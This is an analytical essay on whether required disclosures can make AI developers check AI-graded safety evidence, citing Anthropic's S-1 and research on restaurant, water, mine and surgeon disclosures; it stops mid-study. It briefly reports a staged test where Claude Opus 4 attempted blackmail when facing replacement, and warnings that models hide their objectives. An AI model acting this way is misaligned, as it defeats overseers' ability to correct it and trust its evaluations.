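On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the usual notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum's had 50,400, so length is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is.

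*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also tells investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned models "could undermine that work". It adds that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". That comes close to admitting that some AI-produced safety evidence may become less dependable.

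These sentences are specific to AI, but another leading developer could copy them, and Anthropic could reprint them next year. Investors can't learn from them what share of the safety research models do, or how much of it a person checks. Anthropic also uses the familiar endings, warning that its models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures and that this "could adversely affect our business". Before the filing appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had parodied the style with a warning that a company's products might "precipitate the collapse of civilization". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argued that AI needs a second prospectus because this one covers little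 of the risk to people other than investors.

Anthropic is more specific in its safety documents than in the filing, where it warns in general terms that AI systems might do harm to preserve themselves. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, it reported that the model had attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a staged test in which it faced replacement. Readers can compare that figure with the next model's. A system card describes one model, so it is natural to include numbers, while a prospectus has to cover anything that investors might later sue over. Even so, Anthropic said in its November amendment that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a claim that is easier to check than the general warning.

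### Two ways to disclose the same decision

The developer in the invented grading case could describe its decision in standard wording:

> We evaluate our models using a combination of automated and human review. Although we believe our methods are appropriate, automated methods, including those that use AI, may contain errors or fail to identify all harmful behavior. There can be no assurance that our assessments will prove accurate or complete.

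It could also write this, with an invented figure for its previous model:

> An AI model graded all 10,000 test transcripts that we used to look for serious misconduct. Staff read a random sample of 50 (0.5%) and agreed with every grade. With a sample this small, the grader could still have been wrong about as many as 6% of transcripts. We have not tested the grader on known examples of misconduct. Without its grades, we would have postponed the release. For our previous model, staff read 400 of 8,000 transcripts (5%).

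Almost any developer could publish the first version every year without saying anything false. The second would be false if the developer copied it into its next report, unless the tests were identical. An official who reads the second version can also see that the share of transcripts checked by people has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Both versions count as reporting the reliance in the earlier inequality, but the standard wording leaves almost no chance that a reader will understand the reliance in time to object.

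The share of transcripts graded by AI and the size of the human sample are the hardest entries to turn into boilerplate, because they change with each set of tests and an auditor can compare them with the developer's logs. They also reveal little that a competitor could use. But if every developer soon has AI grade 100% of its transcripts, that share will no longer distinguish one developer from another, and the size of the human sample will matter more.

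The disagreement rate is easier to manipulate. Staff who see the AI's grade before giving their own may defer to it, and "no disagreements" could become the standard answer. The rate is more informative if staff grade the transcripts without seeing the AI's grades and the report states the sample size alongside the rate.

The statement about what would have happened without the AI evidence is the most useful entry and the easiest to turn into boilerplate. No log contains the answer, so every developer could write that it "would have reached the same conclusion on the basis of other evidence". A regulator could reject answers that would fit any company, as the SEC did when it told the building-materials company Eagle Materials that one of its risk factors was "too broad and generic". It would be better for the release committee to record, before it sees the AI's verdict, whether the other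 evidence is enough to approve the release. The developer would then copy that dated answer into its report. In the invented case, an honest committee would have answered no, because it would have had only 50 transcripts to go on.

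## Who reads safety disclosures and whether they can use them

If a developer discloses that humans reviewed 50 out of 10,000 transcripts, readers can object to the sample only if they open the document, find the figure and see what is wrong with it. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue that readers of required disclosures hardly ever do all three.

### Why disclosures go unused

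American law imposes disclosure duties on businesses from payday lenders to dog breeders. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued that such a duty works only if legislators, disclosers and readers all succeed at a long series of tasks. Legislators must pick a problem that information can solve, decide how much disclosure to require and state the requirement clearly. The discloser must interpret the rule, gather the data and present it usefully. Readers must learn that the information exists, find it, understand it and use it in a decision they want to make. If there were ten such tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 11% of the time.

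Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the people who read disclosures have the hardest tasks. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information but only 33 for wanting to make their own decisions. In another, most participants had some college education, yet 40% could not solve a basic probability problem or turn a percentage into a proportion.

Quantity makes disclosures harder to use in two ways. *Overload* means that a single disclosure contains more than its reader can use. The warning that American police give suspects averages 96 words, and a psychologist who studied it estimated that people can process fewer than 75. *Accumulation* means that there are too many separate disclosures, even if each is short. To illustrate, Ben-Shahar and Schneider invented Chris Consumer, who conscientiously reads the label on his toaster's cord, a news site's 3,350 words of terms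 and a pharmacy's 2,023-word privacy notice, and falls asleep over his mortgage papers.

Better drafting can make a single disclosure less overwhelming, but it does little about the number of disclosures people receive. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) describes a federal agency that used experiments to design a much clearer mortgage form. But borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they sign a mortgage, and the agency controls only its own. He compares people's attention to a common pasture that legislatures overgraze because each considers only the problem in front of it.

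Some companies also make their disclosures longer on purpose. *Information Flooding* (Schulz, 2015) describes how Wells Fargo began deducting customers' largest payments first, which emptied accounts sooner and produced more overdraft fees. The bank disclosed the change in one bullet point of a lengthy document, and a judge found that it had gone to great lengths to bury the words. An AI developer could bury a sentence about its grader in the same way.

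Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that a few experts can read disclosures on everyone's behalf. They argue that if enough buyers read closely, companies would volunteer the information without being required to. Companies can also give close readers a better deal without improving it for others. The cable company Comcast let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they wrote in within 30 days, which helped only those who had found the clause. Professional intermediaries such as consumer magazines often rely on their own tests and on users' feedback. Ben-Shahar concludes that intermediaries are "largely substitutes for, not complements to, mandated disclosure".

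### How many people read

The best measurements of how many people read disclosures come from software licences and company accounts. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part. The study tested the theory that a minority of careful buyers can keep sellers honest. At that rate of reading, a seller with 10,000 customers would risk losing at most 20 over a bad clause.

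Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that making software licences easier to find had little effect on how many shoppers read them. Those who did read a licence were just as likely to buy when its terms favoured the seller.

Company reports have a more motivated audience, since investors can lose money by missing something. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) used server records from 2003 to 2012 for EDGAR, the SEC's public database. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after its filing. The median company had nine requests on the filing date, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Who reads financial reports* (2018), which quotes the paper.

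These counts leave out anyone who read the report on the company's own site or through a commercial data service. They also give every reader equal weight. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, found that the average user used the database only a few times a quarter, while a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. Nine requests might include three from analysts whose clients manage billions of dollars. Even so, the slow fall in Baxter's share price suggests that attentive professionals can miss a changed sentence for months.

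### What the critics leave out

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with "roughly 85%" of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case, but objects that they never say what would count as success. He distinguishes *static* disclosure, which helps people choose among the products already on sale, from *dynamic* disclosure, which gives sellers a reason to improve what they offer. Low readership counts heavily against the static purpose, but a seller may still improve its product for fear of how a few readers, or even one, will react. Supporters want AI developers to take more care because they know they will have to disclose, which is a dynamic effect. Disclosure should therefore be judged mainly by whether developers check their graders more carefully, and much less by whether the public understands system cards.

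*Disclosure as Distribution* (2013) adds that partial success is not failure, and notes that the critics concede disclosure can work where some readers are sophisticated, as in securities markets. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, points out that the critics' main argument applies to disclosures meant to support careful deliberation, while others work by influencing a quick judgment. A release notice that began "People checked 0.5% of these results" might embarrass a developer even if few readers could explain the statistics. Bubb also criticises that approach, and he would rather test each disclosure than presume for or against disclosure.

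Another objection is that disclosure fails because of the law around it. An essay in The Regulatory Review describes disclosure as "a fig leaf for not regulating". On this view, no leaflet could make it easy to choose among 30 prescription drug plans, and the problem is that people have to choose at all. Similarly, if the law lets a developer release a model on the strength of an AI grader's verdict, disclosing this clearly to a wide audience leaves the public no better protected unless somebody has the power to respond.

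Expert readers also do the same task more often than Chris Consumer does. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves say that people who make a decision regularly become expert at it. A borrower signs a mortgage perhaps twice in a lifetime, while an official could read the same five developers' answers to the same five questions every quarter. But expertise doesn't guarantee that readers will use a disclosure. Many of the institutions that bought mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis seem to have made little use of the documents describing them.

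### The readers of AI safety reports

Six kinds of reader matter most for AI-produced safety evidence: evaluators, regulators, journalists, rivals, employees and large customers. They face different obstacles.

Independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, have the skills to question a grader but depend on developers for access. Regulators can demand answers but have few AI specialists. Journalists can embarrass a company within hours, but they need a fact their readers can understand. A large customer's lawyers can write questions into the contract.

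Rival developers understand the evidence best and would gain from exposing a weakness. In food labelling, the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink's pomegranate claims while federal regulators were investigating POM's own health claims. A developer that also relies on AI graders has more reason to keep quiet, because any standard it proposes would apply to its own tests.

Employees are the only readers on the list who can easily object before a release. They may already know that staff read only 50 transcripts, and they can compare that with the published report to see whether there is a discrepancy worth raising.

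Safety disclosures are long. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages, and system cards reached 244 pages that spring. At two minutes a page, which is quick for technical text, the risk report takes about six hours to read and a 244-page system card about eight. If five developers each published six system cards and four risk reports of these lengths a year, the total would be 11,040 pages, which would take 368 hours to read, or a little over nine working weeks.

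So someone whose whole job was to read these documents could keep up as they accumulated. A reporter who also covers chip exports and lawsuits, or a customer's security team with 200 other suppliers, could easily fall behind. For the full-time reader, the publication deadline is the harder problem. If the report appears on release day, as California allows, a reader who needs eight hours to get through it will finish after the model is already in use.

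Checking a disclosure takes longer than reading it. To test the grader in the invented case, an evaluator might read 300 transcripts at 15 minutes each, which takes 75 hours, or about a week for two people. The evaluator would also need the transcripts, which only the developer has. Nobody has counted how many people could do this work before a release. Perhaps a few thousand people know enough about testing language models, but many of them work for developers. Probably no more than a few dozen outsiders have the skill, time and early access to do it for any one release.

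A few dozen readers might still be enough. If 30 competent people each had an independent 2% chance of spotting a weak check, the chance that at least one of them would spot it is about 45%. A developer also can't ignore a single official who can delay a release as easily as a software seller can ignore its few careful customers. But if the report leaves out the size of the human sample, the 45% chance falls to nearly zero, because all 30 readers would lack the same fact.

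One determined intermediary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), worked through Anthropic's long August report claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He accepted some of its arguments and rejected others, including the claim that its list of threats was sufficient. He also found the report hard to get through, apologised in advance for misreadings and said several claims were hard to evaluate from outside. The report covered events only up to mid-July, which he thought was a long delay given the current pace of AI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review, had not requested one.

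His review shows that intermediaries sometimes need disclosure. A magazine can buy a blender and test it, but nobody outside Anthropic can buy the more capable of the two internal models that the report describes, because the company is keeping it for internal use. Intermediaries need the developer's help to judge such a model, so disclosure complements their own work. This does not prove that they need a mandate, since Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal voluntarily. A legal duty would matter more for less forthcoming developers, and for the figures that even a forthcoming one would prefer to leave out.

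### Three gaps in AI disclosure rules

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines related rules that require developers to describe their training data. It identifies three fallacies, each a gap between what such rules are supposed to achieve and their actual effect.

The *specification gap* is the gap between what a rule is meant to achieve and the information it requires. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. People who want to know whether a developer used their own information need a way to search the data, which no current rule provides. A rule requiring developers to report only that an AI model graded their safety tests would have the same problem, because it would leave out how reliable the grader is.

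The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues compare it with American food labels, which reformers often cite as a model for AI. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products had labels with the wrong vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A regulator would find it far harder to check a developer's account of its grader than to measure vitamins.

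Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem called the *impact gap*, because readers may not understand it or may have no better product to switch to. For example, most developers train on as much of the internet as they can, so customers who dislike the practice have few alternatives. AI grading could soon be just as common, and a bank that objected to it would struggle to find a leading model whose developer doesn't use it. The bank could still compare how thoroughly developers check their graders, if the reports included comparable figures.

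Shen and colleagues recommend a common format, a narrow aim for each disclosure, and rules that equip intermediaries to analyse what developers disclose. The last recommendation conflicts with Ben-Shahar's view that intermediaries don't need mandates. Shen and colleagues have the better case on AI safety, because so much of the evidence exists only inside the developer.

### When the reader is an AI system

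A reader with one afternoon for a 244-page document will probably ask an AI model to summarise it. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev had ChatGPT summarise companies' reports and transcripts of their investor calls. The summaries were much shorter than the originals and explained share price movements better. An AI model can also compare a new report with last year's in minutes, so it might have caught the extra references to the Food and Drug Administration in Baxter's report.

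Companies adapt their disclosures to software readers. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao et al., 2023) found that companies expecting more downloads by software made their filings easier for software to process. After Loughran and McDonald published a list of words with a negative meaning in finance, those companies also reduced their use of the listed words more than other companies did. The software reading these filings mostly counted words. Current language models are harder to fool by changing vocabulary, but a developer can run its draft report through the models its readers use and reword it until the summaries sound reassuring.

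An official who uses AI to assess disclosures can also rely on it too early. Suppose the official asks a model whether a developer relied too early on its AI grader, and closes the file when the model answers that the safeguards look adequate. Unless someone has measured how well the model answers such questions, the official has made the same mistake, a step further from the transcripts than the developer. If the official's model and the grader come from the same developer, they may also share blind spots, and both could miss the same flaw in the grading.

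The problem is much smaller if the official uses the model to find passages rather than to judge whether the checking was adequate. If the model lists every passage that says how many transcripts people read, with page numbers, a person can check the list in minutes, although discovering a passage the model missed would take longer. A judgment of adequacy can't be checked this way. An official could also test the model by taking 100 old reports, lowering the reported human sample to 0.5% in half of them, and counting how many of the changes the model flags. A one-page form with fixed questions would mostly avoid the problem, because officials could read it without a summary.

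### The chance of a timely reader

In the earlier inequality for the developer's choice, *a* is the chance that someone understands the report in time. With the same invented figures but *r* lowered to 0.8, *a* has to reach about 15% before it is cheaper for the developer to have people check the grader's work. We can split *a* into the chance that a competent person reaches the relevant passage in time and the chance that the passage then gives them enough for an objection. Nobody has measured either chance, so the values below are guesses.

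| Form of the disclosure | Reaches a competent reader in time | Supports an objection | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording in a 244-page system card, published on release day | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Specific figures in the same card | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| The same figures on one page, sent to a named official two weeks before release | 90% | 50% | 45% |

With specific figures alone, *a* stays below 15%, because half the time no competent reader sees them soon enough, and those who do can't see the transcripts. An official with two weeks and the right to ask for transcripts is much more likely to read the figures in time and see the transcripts behind them. On these guesses, naming a reader and a date increases *a* by more than improving the text does, and it requires almost nothing from the developer.

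A high a has little effect if the reader has little power to act. If the official could only write a critical letter, an objection would cost the developer $200,000 instead of the $2 million assumed earlier. Even with a at 45%, the expected cost of an objection would then be $72,000, so the developer would again skip the $250,000 of checking.

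## Where publishing information changed behaviour

Nobody has measured how much an AI developer would lose from a reader's objection (B in the earlier inequality). But economists have measured how restaurants, water suppliers, mines and other businesses responded when their records became public or easier to find. Most improved the figures that researchers tracked, though in some cases safety did not improve.

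### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest health inspection in the window. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants for years. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

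Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of the county's restaurants. Compulsory hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders.

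Restaurants still waiting for their first graded inspection served as a comparison group for revenue. There was no such group for inspection scores, because every restaurant inspected after the rule took effect received a card. Inspectors might have become more lenient once a low score could hurt a business, and Jin and Leslie relied on the hospital figures to rule that out.

Those figures have not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began. The main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling across the region by 1998. In Orange County, which has no restaurant grades, the salmonella rate fell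 by 41% that year, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" of about the same size.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that admissions in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data removes the effect and shows that northern California is a poor comparison. The critics' argument is stronger, because a method that finds the same benefit where nothing changed can't show that the grades caused it.

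Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue. Diners probably responded to the cards, which gave restaurants a reason to seek an A, but there is no longer good evidence that the food became safer. Lenient inspectors may explain some of the higher scores, and the Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego. The episode matters beyond restaurants because Fung, Graham and Weil treated the Los Angeles cards as a model of effective disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, and the illness figure came up in most of the debates that Ho and colleagues found.

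The standard format may also have mattered more than compulsion. Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until they did, restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to show it. Their scores rose by 3.9%, compared with 5.3% under the mandate. However, these restaurants may have been preparing for an expected mandate.

### Drinking water

Every American community water supplier has had to produce an annual report on contaminants and violations since 1999. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to customers, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods. Bennear and Olmstead compared the two groups in Massachusetts before and after the rule in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. The large suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years. Having to mail the reports cut their violations by 30 to 44%, and the more serious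 health violations by 40 to 57%. The underlying study, *The impacts of the "right to know"*, covered 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003.

*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) repeated the analysis with 46,900 water suppliers across the country. It matched each supplier that had to publish its report with a similar one that only had to provide it on request. Publication reduced health violations by about 33%, and the reduction lasted until the data ended in 2001. The national data did not clearly confirm that mailing the reports helps, since the effect appeared in one version of the analysis but not in another.

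The national result has weaknesses too. When Baker and colleagues excluded suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and controlled more flexibly for size, they could no longer detect an effect. Government auditors have also estimated that states correctly report only 76% of health violations to the federal agency. Even so, two datasets point to a reduction of roughly a third, which is large for a rule that only required suppliers to publish a report.

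### Mines and workplace fines

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded through the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks, which required SEC-registered mine owners to list their safety citations in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, American companies must also file a notice within four business days. This information was already public, because the mine-safety agency posted inspection results on its website, usually within 24 hours.

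The rule nevertheless seems to have made mines safer. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of registered companies with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The lower output is some evidence that the mines changed how they worked, because arguing with inspectors over citations would not have slowed production.

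Public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on large registered companies than on small private ones, regardless of what the reports contained. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that followed similar accidents and applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law similarly, which makes public anger a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

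In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about serious violators. The threshold was a fine of $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, and the releases went to local media and trade publications. Workplaces fined just above and just below the threshold make a fair comparison, because which side a fine falls on is largely a matter of luck. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to estimate how publicity affected other workplaces, and found that they complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

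Researchers see a workplace's violations only if an inspector visits, and publicity might change which workplaces inspectors visit. Johnson sets out this problem formally in the study's *Online Appendix*. The fall in injuries is reassuring because it does not rest on counts of violations alone. The American Economic Association warns in an article about the research that the effect of publicity could shrink as unions and local newspapers decline.

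In this case, a public agency inspected the workplace, decided that the company had broken the law and announced the fine. The company itself disclosed nothing. The closest equivalent for AI would be a regulator announcing that a named developer had relied on an untested grader to approve a release. That would require a rule against doing so.

### Fracking and greenhouse gases

Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas, and the salty wastewater can reach rivers. Many American states now require them to disclose details of their wells and fluids. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) examined water-quality readings from before and after these rules took effect. The salts that indicate fracking fell by 9 to 14% in surface water, while drilling did not fall significantly. The improvement was greatest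 where local media and activists were strong. An earlier version by Bonetti and colleagues reported a fall of up to 17% and fewer wastewater spills.

States introduced their rules at different times, so researchers could compare places with a rule to places still without one. But a state worried enough to require disclosure may also have supervised its wells more closely, and the effects of disclosure and supervision are hard to separate. A major strength of the study is that it measured salt in rivers, which a company cannot change by rewording its disclosures.

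The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program shows what can happen when only some sites have to report. Since 2010 it has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, which the government publishes. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants covered by the rule cut their emission rates by 7%, and that plants with publicly traded owners cut them further. But when companies owned plants on both sides of the threshold, emission rates at their exempt plants rose by 25 to 60%, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024). Part of the improvement may therefore have come from companies shifting emissions to plants that did not have to report.

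### Better scores without better safety

Report cards for surgeons did more damage. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery for hospitals and individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses. Turning away patients with those risks improves the surgeon's published record.

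*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national records of elderly heart patients to compare the two states that published report cards with the rest of the country. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals operated on fewer severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not count. The cards did help match patients to suitable hospitals. But overall, the study found that treatment cost more and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run.

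A developer can make accurate results look better by choosing easy tests, much as a surgeon can by choosing low-risk patients. A grader that catches 98% of obvious misconduct but only 40% of subtle deception would catch 69% overall on a test with 150 planted examples of each. If the developer instead planted 270 obvious examples and 30 subtle ones, the same grader would catch 92%. The developer could also have five models grade the same transcripts and accurately report only the verdicts of the one that flagged the fewest.

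Water suppliers have used a similar method. Under the federal rule on bacteria, a larger supplier was in violation if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with three positives out of 50, or 6%, could take ten more samples and, if all were clean, bring the rate down to the permitted 5%. *Sampling out*, a study that Bennear co-wrote, found evidence of this in the records of more than 500 Massachusetts systems, and estimated that a significant number of further violations would have been found without the extra samples. Suppliers can also affect lead results by choosing which homes to test. UMass Amherst reports that after the contamination of the water in Flint, Michigan, federal guidance discouraged suppliers from sampling lower-risk homes. An AI developer could similarly halve its reported rate of misconduct by adding 10,000 harmless conversations to a test of 10,000.

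Businesses do not always neglect problems that readers of their disclosures overlook. Adding more disinfectant to drinking water kills bacteria but leaves by-products that may cause cancer, so water suppliers could have reduced the bacterial violations that alarm customers at the risk of more by-product violations. Baker and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none, although by-product violations were too rare for a firm conclusion.

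### How a few readers can be enough

Few people open most required disclosures, and these studies do not suggest that water reports or mining companies' accounts are opened more often. The rules seem to have worked by changing what managers noticed, what they could compare themselves with, and whom they feared.

Managers may learn from assembling their own figures. Baker and colleagues think this most likely explains the cleaner water, because suppliers improved by similar amounts whatever their customers' income, race or politics. Bennear and Olmstead had earlier favoured political pressure, arguing that suppliers already reported violations to the state and so learned nothing new. The two explanations are compatible, because a supplier may know about a violation for years before it works out how to prevent the next one. In the invented grading case, the people who approved the release saw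 only the line "no serious misconduct found". If a form had required them to enter the size of the human sample, they would have seen that it was 50 before anyone outside did.

Measuring may not be enough to change behaviour, though. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that industrial facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the government published the data, but apparently not in response to measurement alone. Tomar had expected investors and environmental groups to push facilities to make cuts, according to SMU Cox, the business school where he teaches. Instead, facilities compared themselves with their peers, and worry about future legislation seems to have given them a reason to catch up.

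AI developers could use one another's reports in this way. A developer whose staff read 0.5% of transcripts would have trouble defending that figure internally if its rivals read 5%. But the comparison can also lower standards. If the rivals read 0.1%, the same developer might decide it was being too careful.

Where outside pressure mattered, it came from small groups. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly responses from their workers. Mutual funds sold shares in mining companies after danger notices, and funds committed to socially responsible investing sold the most. For an AI developer, the closest equivalents are its own researchers, who can resign or speak out, and a few large customers.

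### Conditions the successes shared

Five conditions recur in the cases where disclosure worked well: a comparable measure, an outcome that someone can check, repeated reporting, an audience able to penalise the discloser, and an action that the discloser controls. This list is a judgment based on a handful of cases, and the selection makes disclosure look more effective than it is, because studies that find an effect attract more attention. Ho and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. They cite, for example, research finding that nursing home report cards led patients to choose better homes, but only to a minimal extent.

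| Condition | Where it held | A report of reliance on AI safety judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable measure | Hygiene grades; tons of carbon dioxide | Poor. Developers can compare how much people checked, but there is no agreed measure of safety |
| Outcome someone can check | Injuries in mines; salt in rivers | Partial. Logs can confirm the checking, but a grader's mistakes may stay hidden |
| Repeated reporting | Annual water reports; mines' quarterly accounts | Good, if every release or quarter brings the same questions |
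| Audience able to impose a cost | Diners, workers and investors | Partial. Regulators and large customers could, but few have the power or the alternatives |
| Action the discloser controls | Cleaning a kitchen; preventing a spill | Good. A developer can have people read more transcripts or test the grader |

The last condition is the easiest for a developer to meet. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model is safe, but any developer can pay ten people to read transcripts for six weeks. A duty to report on checking therefore covers something the developer controls, which might not be true of a duty to publish a safety score.

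The poor result on the first condition matters most. Suppose one developer reports three cases of serious misconduct in 10,000 transcripts and another reports 30. Readers can't tell whether the second model is worse or its developer set harder tests or used a better grader. A developer that improves its grader may look more dangerous in its next report, so a developer that wants to look safe has a reason to keep a weak grader. In Los Angeles, county inspectors at least scored restaurants using a common list of deductions, such as five points for food at the wrong temperature.

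Leslie himself doubted that grade cards like those for restaurants would work in every industry. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), he said that a grade for health insurers would mean different things to a customer who wants low costs and one who wants the best care. Insurers might also try to raise their grade even if its criteria were poor. Buyers of AI models differ at least as much. A bank may care most about fraud, and a biology laboratory about whether a model will help make a pathogen.

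Figures on how many transcripts staff check are easier to compare, but developers can game them once they matter. Staff who skim 2,000 transcripts for 15 seconds each check a higher percentage than staff who study 200 properly. The share of misconduct that each developer's grader catches would be comparable if outsiders gave every grader the same planted examples, but it would cover only the kinds of misconduct those outsiders had thought of.

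In several of these studies, publicity gave more force to outside judgments of the businesses. Inspectors had scored the restaurants, cited the mines and fined the workplaces, and the law defined what counted as a water violation. Bennear and Olmstead therefore describe disclosure as a complement to existing pollution rules, not a replacement. A developer reporting that it relied on an AI grader would be publishing a fact that no inspector had judged. Fracking is the most hopeful precedent because its new rules required disclosure without setting new limits on pollution. Even there, activists could compare what companies reported with the state of the local river.

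### What an objection would cost a developer

The earlier calculation put B at $2 million. If a named official receives the figures two weeks before the release, human checking becomes worthwhile once an objection would cost more than about $650,000. If the same figures are published in a long system card on release day, the threshold is about $2.9 million, because so few readers would object in time.

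The mining study gives some idea of how large B could be. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when a company reported an imminent-danger order. For a listed AI developer worth $500 billion, the same fall would mean a loss of about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times the assumed figure. But investors in mining companies know that such an order means an inspector has found a danger serious enough to demand immediate action. Investors have no settled way to interpret a human sample of 0.5%, and the developer can reply that its grader is reliable and that nobody has shown otherwise, so its share price might not move at all.

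B could therefore be negligible or far more than the cost of checking, depending heavily on whether someone with authority has defined adequate checking. A regulator could begin with a modest standard, such as a minimum catch rate on shared examples for any grader whose verdict settles a release decision. A developer reporting a lower rate would then be admitting that it had missed a public standard, and customers, employees and investors could object without understanding sampling.

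## When disclosure protects the discloser

Disclosing a weakness can also shield a developer from blame. Suppose a developer releases a new model with the statement "Our model helped to evaluate itself, and we judge the risk acceptable." A regulator could respond by asking for the test transcripts. But the developer's staff might feel they can check less because they have disclosed this. The developer's lawyers could call the statement a warning, and a court could take it as a sign of careful procedure. People often call all these effects *legal cover*, although the effect on staff isn't a legal one.

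### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people give more honest advice when they must disclose a conflict of interest. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one group, estimators read a note in large bold type disclosing this conflict of interest.

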